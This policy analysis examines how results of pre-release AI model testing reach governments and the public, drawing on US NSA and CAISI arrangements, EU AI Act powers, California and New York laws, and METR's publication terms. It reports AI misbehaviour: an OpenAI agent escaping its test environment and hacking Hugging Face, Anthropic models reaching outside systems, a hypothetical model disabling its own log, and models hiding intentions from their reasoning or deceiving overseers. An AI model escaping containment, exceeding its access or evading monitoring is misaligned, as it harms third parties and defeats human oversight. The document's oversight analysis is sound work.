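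In December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei named neither the models nor the sources, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is true, officials have been stopping releases under a scheme the order describes as voluntary, and outsiders cannot check whether their reasons were sound.

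### The dispute over British access

In September 2026 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

A senior American official defended the request, saying that the developers were "American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic appeared to comply. It did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to UK AISI and said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

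The official wanted to go first in order to secure American systems, and the same reason applies to Britain. British banks and hospitals use much of the same software, and attackers can reach them just as easily. UK AISI also finds flaws that others miss, such as the universal jailbreak it found for GPT-5.5. If American reviewers used their full 30 days and the developer kept its launch date, British testers might have no time with the model before release, and the developer would lose the chance to fix the flaws they would have found.

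The administration reportedly reversed its position in October. A similar dispute could arise over the next model, because the order gives American officials a say in choosing trusted partners. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

### The NSA's two jobs

Unlike CAISI, the NSA has a reason to want some flaws left unfixed. It helps defend American government systems but also breaks into foreign ones. If an NSA analyst learns of a flaw in a widely used program, the agency's defenders will want the maker to fix it, while their colleagues in intelligence may want to use it against another country.

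The United States has a procedure for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its rules in November 2017. They work roughly as follows:

1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosure or secrecy.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies on a review board, which include the Treasury and the Commerce Department as well as the intelligence services. They have five business days to agree or object.
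3. If the agencies disagree, the board weighs how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for spying, and how disclosure would affect companies and allies.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the maker within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision each year.

The process favours disclosure in principle, but outsiders can see few of the results. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which did not reveal how many the government withheld.

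For more than five years, the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and used it to break into computers. After hackers obtained the NSA's attack code, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The hackers published the code in April. In May other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

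The process does not fit AI models well. The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were ordinary enough to qualify, but a jailbreak that makes a chatbot discuss nerve agents may not meet the rules' definition of a vulnerability. The rules also make an exception for information that an agency holds under an agreement with a partner. The agency reports such a flaw to the board's chair without the normal review. A confidentiality agreement meant to protect a developer could therefore keep the agencies most likely to argue for fixing a flaw from learning about it.

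The 30-day window creates a larger version of the same problem. A covered frontier model is by definition very good at hacking. If the NSA can run one for a month before banks and software makers get access, the agency could find flaws in many other companies' products while almost nobody else has a comparable tool. The framework may forbid this, since the order calls for requirements on use, but nobody outside the process can check.

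However, the order also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that could have the opposite effect. In the clearinghouse, now called GOLD EAGLE, the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order gives the NSA a consulting role. According to Protect Democracy's filing, the White House has not said which companies take part or on what terms.

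A dispute over encryption in December 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge the NSA's motives. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration reportedly asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it.

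The conversations had been going on in private since the summer. In early December, sooner than the companies had expected, the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI then announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

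The NSA has disputed part of this. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency denied it was slowing AI. The NSA would not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

Supporters of confidential reporting can fairly claim this as a success. The findings stayed secret for months, and the government eventually told people how to protect themselves. But during those months the NSA, which reads other countries' encrypted messages, knew about the progress while banks and foreign governments did not. There is no evidence that the NSA exploited the findings. An agency might request a pause either to keep everyone's encryption safe or to keep its rivals from catching up.

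Britain has a milder version of the conflict. Its National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which runs a similar process for deciding whether to disclose flaws. UK AISI is part of the science and technology department, so an intelligence agency is not automatically the first to receive a finding. CAISI has the same advantage because it is in the Commerce Department, but the executive order removes much of that advantage.

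### A customer, a regulator and an opponent in court

The US government is also a customer of the developers that confide in it. The executive order directs officials to help federal agencies, state governments and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. An agency that knew about a model's weaknesses before other customers did could use that knowledge to bargain over price or demand special terms.

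CAISI, which invites developers to share problems, is part of the Commerce Department, and so is the bureau that imposed the June export controls on Anthropic. Nothing public shows whether CAISI is allowed to pass its findings to that bureau. A cautious company lawyer would assume it is, and might advise colleagues to share less with CAISI.

The government and Anthropic have also been in court over the Pentagon's decision to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. In such a dispute, a confidential finding that Claude had deceived its testers would be useful to the government's lawyers.

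These conflicts do not justify keeping dangerous findings from the state. Governments need to know about a model that can attack power grids, whatever else they might do with the information. But developers would have less reason to withhold findings if the agreements barred officials from using them in purchasing decisions and unrelated lawsuits, and if the public could read those clauses. A civilian testing agency with a legal duty to pass on urgent threats would reduce the conflict further, because the NSA would receive the findings it needed without controlling all of them.

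### What freedom-of-information law can reach

Americans can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but four of its exemptions could keep most pre-release test results secret.

| Exemption | What it protects | How it might apply to a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | The NSA's threshold, test questions and many of its results |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret | Almost anything about the NSA's activities, under a 1959 law |
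| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information obtained from outside the government | Model details and internal results that a developer supplied |
| 5 | Advice and opinions that officials exchange before a decision | Draft reports and recommendations about a release |

The fourth exemption is broad. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that business information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer could easily meet that test for the size of an unreleased model.

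A score that CAISI's own staff produced is harder to withhold on that ground, because the government did not simply obtain it from the developer. CAISI could still argue that releasing the score would reveal the developer's secrets, or that the score was part of officials' private deliberations. The deliberation argument is weaker for facts than for advice. FOIA requires agencies to release any parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the parts they may withhold. A requester therefore has a better chance of getting results from an unclassified CAISI test of a model already on sale than of getting anything from the NSA.

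Companies that share details of threats with the government under a 2015 cybersecurity law receive protection from lawsuits and public-records requests. GOLD EAGLE relies on those protections, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them, according to Protect Democracy's filing.

In August 2026 Protect Democracy requested the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the scheme, which is much less than asking for test results. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE. It sued on 1 September after the agencies produced nothing. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

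British law offers a similar route, since UK AISI belongs to a government department that must answer information requests. The law also has similar exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information received in confidence. In both countries, a request is most likely to succeed after a model's release, when it is too late to affect the release decision.

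## The view that the law should require some findings to be reported

OpenAI's contracts, the Frontier Model Forum's exchange and CAISI's testing agreements all depend on the developer's consent. Supporters of a reporting law expect developers to withhold consent when a finding would hurt them. A company loses little by reporting a flaw it fixed in a day, but reporting a finding that could delay a launch does it much more harm, and the company may lose customers to a rival that kept quiet. A law can require both companies to report.

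The European think tank interface made a related argument when the industry was resisting compulsory outside assessment of AI models, citing Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as proof that profit distorts a company's checks on itself. But Enron and Wirecard had outside auditors, who signed off on false accounts. Their collapses suggest that the law also has to specify whom outside assessors answer to.

A law that punishes developers for failing to report problems they know about, but does not require them to look for any, could make matters worse by strengthening the incentive to stay ignorant, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave described. The European Union requires the largest developers to test as well as report, while American state laws rely more on what developers choose to look for.

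### The EU's powers to demand information

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the European market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It must state the purpose of a request and set a deadline, and it can fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers. The power covers only developers, so METR would not have to answer a request. But the Commission could ask OpenAI for a report that METR had written, and OpenAI could not refuse by citing an NDA that protects its own secrets.

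If the documents are not enough, or if officials are investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), their access can include the model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. No known voluntary agreement gives outsiders this much access.

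The Commission may struggle to find suitable experts. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular all work with developers, so the people who know the models best may seem less independent than other candidates. But the Commission only has to weigh these ties, so it can still appoint these evaluators.

In return for this access, Article 78 requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. Article 78(2) also requires authorities to secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. Authorities can still issue warnings, and the Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. A developer cannot assume that a finding will stay within the EU, but it has a clearer promise of confidentiality than Executive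 Order 14409 gives American companies.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details for developers. A company can show that it is meeting the Act's requirements by following the code or by some other means. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

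Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model before release. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. The evaluators must agree to protect commercial secrets.

The developer must send the AI Office a Model Report by the day the model goes on sale, redacting only what national security law requires. The report includes all test results relevant to understanding the risks, at least five random samples from each relevant test, and an account of whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to release. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

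The code is weaker on the testers' own reports, which the developer must attach only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A developer could describe a tester's result in its own words and leave out the tester's more worrying interpretation. The AI Office would then have to suspect that something was missing and ask for it.

In the earlier example of the model that switches off its log, the 1 March finding probably belongs in the Model Report, because loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Officials would then learn of it around the release on 1 May, two months after the tester did and too late to influence the launch. The public might see only a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken its safeguards.

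Samwald and colleagues set better terms for evaluators who test a model after its release. Developers must give some of these evaluators free access, and may not retaliate when they publish their findings, as long as they test responsibly. A developer can delay publication for at most 30 business days, unless disclosure would materially increase the risk or there is another exceptional reason. That is about six weeks, close to CERT/CC's 45 days. Evaluators who test before release have no such limit on how long a developer can delay publication.

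Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

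Almost all of these require that someone was harmed. A high score on a hacking test does not qualify, nor does a jailbreak that nobody has misused. The incident rules therefore cover few of the findings that partner testing normally produces, and the Model Report has to cover the rest.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff.

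The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies received them. The Commission asked, among other things, what access developers give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*. A developer that ignored a tester's warning would have to admit this or risk a fine for a misleading answer.

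During testing in the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while Anthropic's models reached the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman had warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

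The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption put testing outside the Commission's authority. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an agent on another company's live servers was operating in such conditions. The code also supports the Commission's case, since signatories promise to track and report serious incidents over a model's whole life, including its development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so a court may have to decide.

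The Commission's argument is stronger when a developer uses a model internally. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses can be exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. On that reading, a developer could not avoid its duties by restricting such a model to its own staff.

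The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or ordered access to a model yet. The requests show that the Commission can make companies answer questions, but they do not yet show that it learns of dangerous findings sooner.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*, and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a very capable model could fall outside the law if its developer trained it efficiently. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

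A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent threat to life, the limit is 24 hours, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone tampers with, steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
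- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last can apply before anybody is hurt, and it leaves out deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The exclusion is understandable, because Apollo Research routinely sets up such situations and the state would otherwise receive many reports of staged misbehaviour. But it also exempts many of the most relevant findings from partner testing. In the example, if the model switched off its log during an ordinary programming task, the developer might have to report it by 16 March, provided that it agreed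 the behaviour showed a catastrophic risk. The developer would have nothing to report if the tester had designed the task to see whether the model would do this.

California does require one kind of report that can reach the state before release. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. If the developer was already using the March model in its own research and had assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so, the tester's finding could appear in the next summary. But the developer writes the summary, and the tester has no right to check it.

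At release, a large developer must publish a summary of the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe how third parties were involved. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the developer can put all this in the system card. The law does not require the developer to publish a tester's own report or reveal that it refused permission for one. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that withheld an alarming result and then called the model safe could face a penalty.

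California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the legislature's digest of *Artificial intelligence models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that officials may still share the reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. That may worry developers that trust the state government but not the federal government.

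New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline would help after a theft or an attack, but it does little to get partner testing results reported, because most of them will not count as incidents in either state.

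### Federal law and bills

Congress could override both state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. California has prepared for a federal system by letting developers meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal one that the state accepts as equivalent.

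In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would go further than either state. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A large developer could easily afford the fine for one day, but not for a violation that lasted months.

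### When a non-disclosure agreement gives way

These laws require the developer to report, but they do not free the tester to speak. OpenAI's researcher terms allow disclosures required by law, yet neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires the tester to report anything. Any member of the public can use California's incident channel, including an evaluator. If the evaluator had signed an NDA, the developer might still sue or refuse to work with the evaluator again.

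Whistleblower law protects employees much better than outside testers. SB 53 bars contracts that stop certain employees from telling the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature's analysis of *Artificial intelligence models* also describes the protections as for employees. A METR researcher with "employee-like access" to Anthropic is probably not an Anthropic employee, and the six people from Apollo Research inside OpenAI are in a similar position. They may see as much as the companies' own safety staff and have less protection if they report it. The RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection.

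Federal law helps outside testers in narrower cases. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. The rule could matter if a developer told investors that a model was safe after a tester had shown otherwise. A 2016 trade secrets law also protects people who confidentially reveal a secret to an official to report a suspected violation of the law. Neither covers a finding that is alarming but suggests no violation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover dangers as well as violations and protect independent contractors.

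European law offers more protection. The EU's whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and contractors' staff as well as employees. Someone who reasonably believes that a report is necessary to reveal a breach does not violate an NDA by making it, and cannot waive that right. The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to Pimlico's summary of the AI Office's guidance, and the AI Office has opened an anonymous reporting channel. Going to the press is riskier, since the directive normally requires a person to report to the authorities first.

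The Code of Practice goes a little beyond breaches. In it, Samwald and colleagues describe a healthy company as one that does not retaliate against people who did work for it if they tell the authorities about a systemic risk. This wording appears to include outside testers, but it is only an example of good practice, and it would be of limited use to a tester in San Francisco or London whose contract is under local law.

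Legislators could close most of this gap by extending protection to anyone who assesses a model under an agreement with its developer. The tester could then report a serious danger to a named authority without the developer's permission, but the NDA would still stop it from telling a newspaper or a rival.

### Lessons from compulsory reporting of software flaws

Security experts have long worried about who ends up with such reports. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report certain flaws. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

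In October 2023, while legislators were negotiating the law, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the 24-hour rule. Few makers can fix a flaw in a day, so the experts feared that governments would collect reports of unfixed flaws, which spies could use and hackers could steal. They wanted a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attack, and a reporting deadline that started only once a fix was available.

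The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but lets the national team delay forwarding a report when there are good security reasons. It also exempts flaws from reporting if a researcher has found them but no attacker has used them. This limits the harm, because a spy agency learns less from a flaw that is already in use. The system is too new for its safety record to mean much.

China's rule, in force since September 2021, is much broader. Makers must report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. Researchers generally may not publish before a fix exists, or give details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in the widely used Log4j software. An Alibaba Cloud engineer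 had found the flaw and reported it to Log4j's maintainers.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese spies benefit from the rule. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares its reports with other bodies, including one run by the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hackers based in China were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the rule was a likely reason. Neither source proves that a particular reported flaw led to a particular attack, which outsiders could rarely establish. But the route from the reporting system to the spies is documented well enough that a developer would be right to worry about a similar one elsewhere.

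AI reporting laws carry less of this risk when the first report describes the danger without explaining how to reproduce it. The Code of Practice partly works this way. A developer's first incident report covers the harm, the model involved and the response, but the developer can leave the prompts that caused the incident for a later report. Model Reports are more sensitive because they contain samples from dangerous tests. The AI Office will hold these reports for every leading model whose developer follows the code. Article 78 obliges the office to protect them, but a single breach there could expose them all.

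## The view that evaluators should be free to publish

Reporting laws can get a finding to officials, but a model's users may still see only the developer's summary. Supporters of this view want outside evaluators to be free to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval. They generally accept that a developer may remove trade secrets or the wording of a jailbreak, but they object to terms, like those OpenAI sets for its suppliers, that let the developer block a whole report.

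### The case for publication

Customers learn very little from hearing that experts tested a model if they don't know what the experts concluded. The experts may have had only three days, looked at only one kind of danger, or found a serious problem that the developer decided not to fix.

If an evaluator needs a developer's permission to publish criticism, readers also cannot tell how far to trust the evaluator's praise. Giving up this veto therefore helps an honest developer, because readers have more reason to believe good results.

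Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, as well as their conclusions. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends heavily on judgement, and readers need the evidence to decide whether that judgement was sound.

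Cotra expects other developers to benefit too. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public information. Outside scientists could also join the debate. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but they gain much less than company employees do from building AI quickly. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

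Even Cotra's preferred example is not fully open. When METR investigated how an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra may be right that a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can, but no reader could rerun the analysis.

### How METR's terms changed

METR's experience is the best test of this view because METR has described its terms with several developers. It wrote in its Frontier Risk Report that some companies used to require it to submit certain reports for "review and approval". Its agreements have since become less restrictive, though not steadily.

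In the summer of 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft on 20 August and showed them which passages it planned to remove. METR could question Anthropic's staff and ask for more evidence. Anthropic also allowed METR to ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen in an early checkpoint of Opus 4, which the two testers' confidentiality agreements might otherwise have prevented.

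Anthropic initially told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave its real intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

However, METR was not free to publish. It had signed a "mutual nondisclosure agreement", so its review "went through a publication review process by Anthropic". METR understood informally that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. But that informal understanding would have given METR little protection if Anthropic had disliked the conclusions.

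METR reviewed two more Anthropic reports in early 2026. Both times it published two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one of a later version, and told readers to rely on the first review. This stopped Anthropic from erasing a criticism by fixing the passage that prompted it. It also let readers see how much the outside review had improved the report.

The Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, went further, because METR's agreements with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI "did not give them the right to approve this industry-level publication". Each company could decide which non-public information about itself appeared, though. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication "as a notice rather than a request for approval", and made minor edits in response to their comments.

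Each company could still "exit silently" until it had approved the release of its non-public information. A company that disliked how the assessment was going could have left without readers knowing that it had taken part. All four stayed, but METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

The six METR staff who began working inside Anthropic in the autumn have similar terms. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions about Claude's safety without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), so how free they are depends on how it uses that right.

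### How a redaction statement works

METR deals with redactions by telling readers about them. The evaluator reaches its conclusions using everything it has seen, and the developer then marks what it wants removed. The evaluator publishes a short statement on whether the missing material mattered to its conclusions, so readers who can't see that material still know whether the published evidence is enough to support the conclusions.

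For the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic asked METR to comment on four things:

- the general nature and extent of the redactions
- whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were convincing
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency
- whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions fairly small and agreed that the missing details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models. Only two omissions mattered to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of information it had left out.

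The Frontier Risk Report stated more generally that, except where it noted otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR admitted that this judgement of importance was subjective. METR let companies remove some interesting supporting details without telling readers, and it had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.

A developer can also avoid redactions by leaving evidence out of its report from the start. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no marked redactions for METR to comment on, so a statement that covered only marked redactions would have implied that nothing was missing. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not consider whether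 Anthropic should have published more.

The earlier example of the model that switches off its log shows another limit. Suppose the tester worked under the terms METR agreed with Anthropic for its later reviews, which let the company redact "any non-public information". The behaviour of an unreleased checkpoint is non-public, so the developer could remove the finding. The tester could still write that the model was riskier than the developer claimed and that the main reason for this judgement was missing from the report. Customers would know that something was wrong, but not that they should keep the log where the model could not reach it.

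### Anthropic's redactions in November 2026

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was a much harder test of these terms. Its staff spent 11 weeks on it, held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

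Part of the evidence is public. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when it included other developers' models. It offered two possible explanations, which readers can weigh for themselves: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

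They cannot do the same with most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Outside scientists would have been most useful for this evidence because it was unclear.

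The Frontier Risk Report had much less missing, probably because METR was studying whether AI agents inside companies could start operating without permission. It could answer that partly from its own tests and from published research. Measuring how fast a company is improving its models depends much more on figures that only the company has.

Anthropic described its redactions as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, because rivals who learned which methods had worked for Anthropic might catch up, and a tighter race could leave everyone less time for safety work. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot tell how many it would have made for that reason alone.

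Anthropic refused to show the evidence even to legislators. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company in November to explain the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and said Anthropic was still assessing the trade-off.

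Anthropic could let others check METR's work without publishing the evidence. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies in other industries protect sensitive documents by having outsiders read them in review rooms on site. Anthropic could admit a second evaluator or a few independent scientists on those terms and let them tell the public whether they agreed with METR.

A companion review showed how much readers can gain when an evaluator has seen the private version of a report. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also said that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated a figure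 of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold meant to give early warning of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, but it let METR publish the disagreement.

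### What makes an evaluator independent

The right to publish is of little use to an evaluator that can't see enough to reach a conclusion, or that has strong reasons to please the developer. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, therefore sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including that evaluators must have "sufficient technical access" to assess what they are testing. Charnock and colleagues object that the standard does not specify when each kind of access is necessary, so a developer and an evaluator could still disagree about what is sufficient.

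They propose giving evaluators more access when the stakes are higher. Ordinary prompting might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability would call for some access to the model's internals and substantial information about it. If the decision to release a model depends on the test, evaluators might need full access. This would also help readers, who could see whether an evaluator had the access its conclusion required.

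Financial ties are easier to regulate. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses. Losing a developer's goodwill would harm METR less than it would harm most testers. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

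Personal ties are harder to deal with. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close connections to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's disclosure lets readers take the ties into account but does not remove them. A strict rule against such ties would exclude many qualified evaluators, because few people understand these models well and many of them know each other.

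Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, so a bank cannot send them away when it dislikes their report. METR can publish its conclusions about this year's models, but it needs Anthropic's permission to examine next year's.

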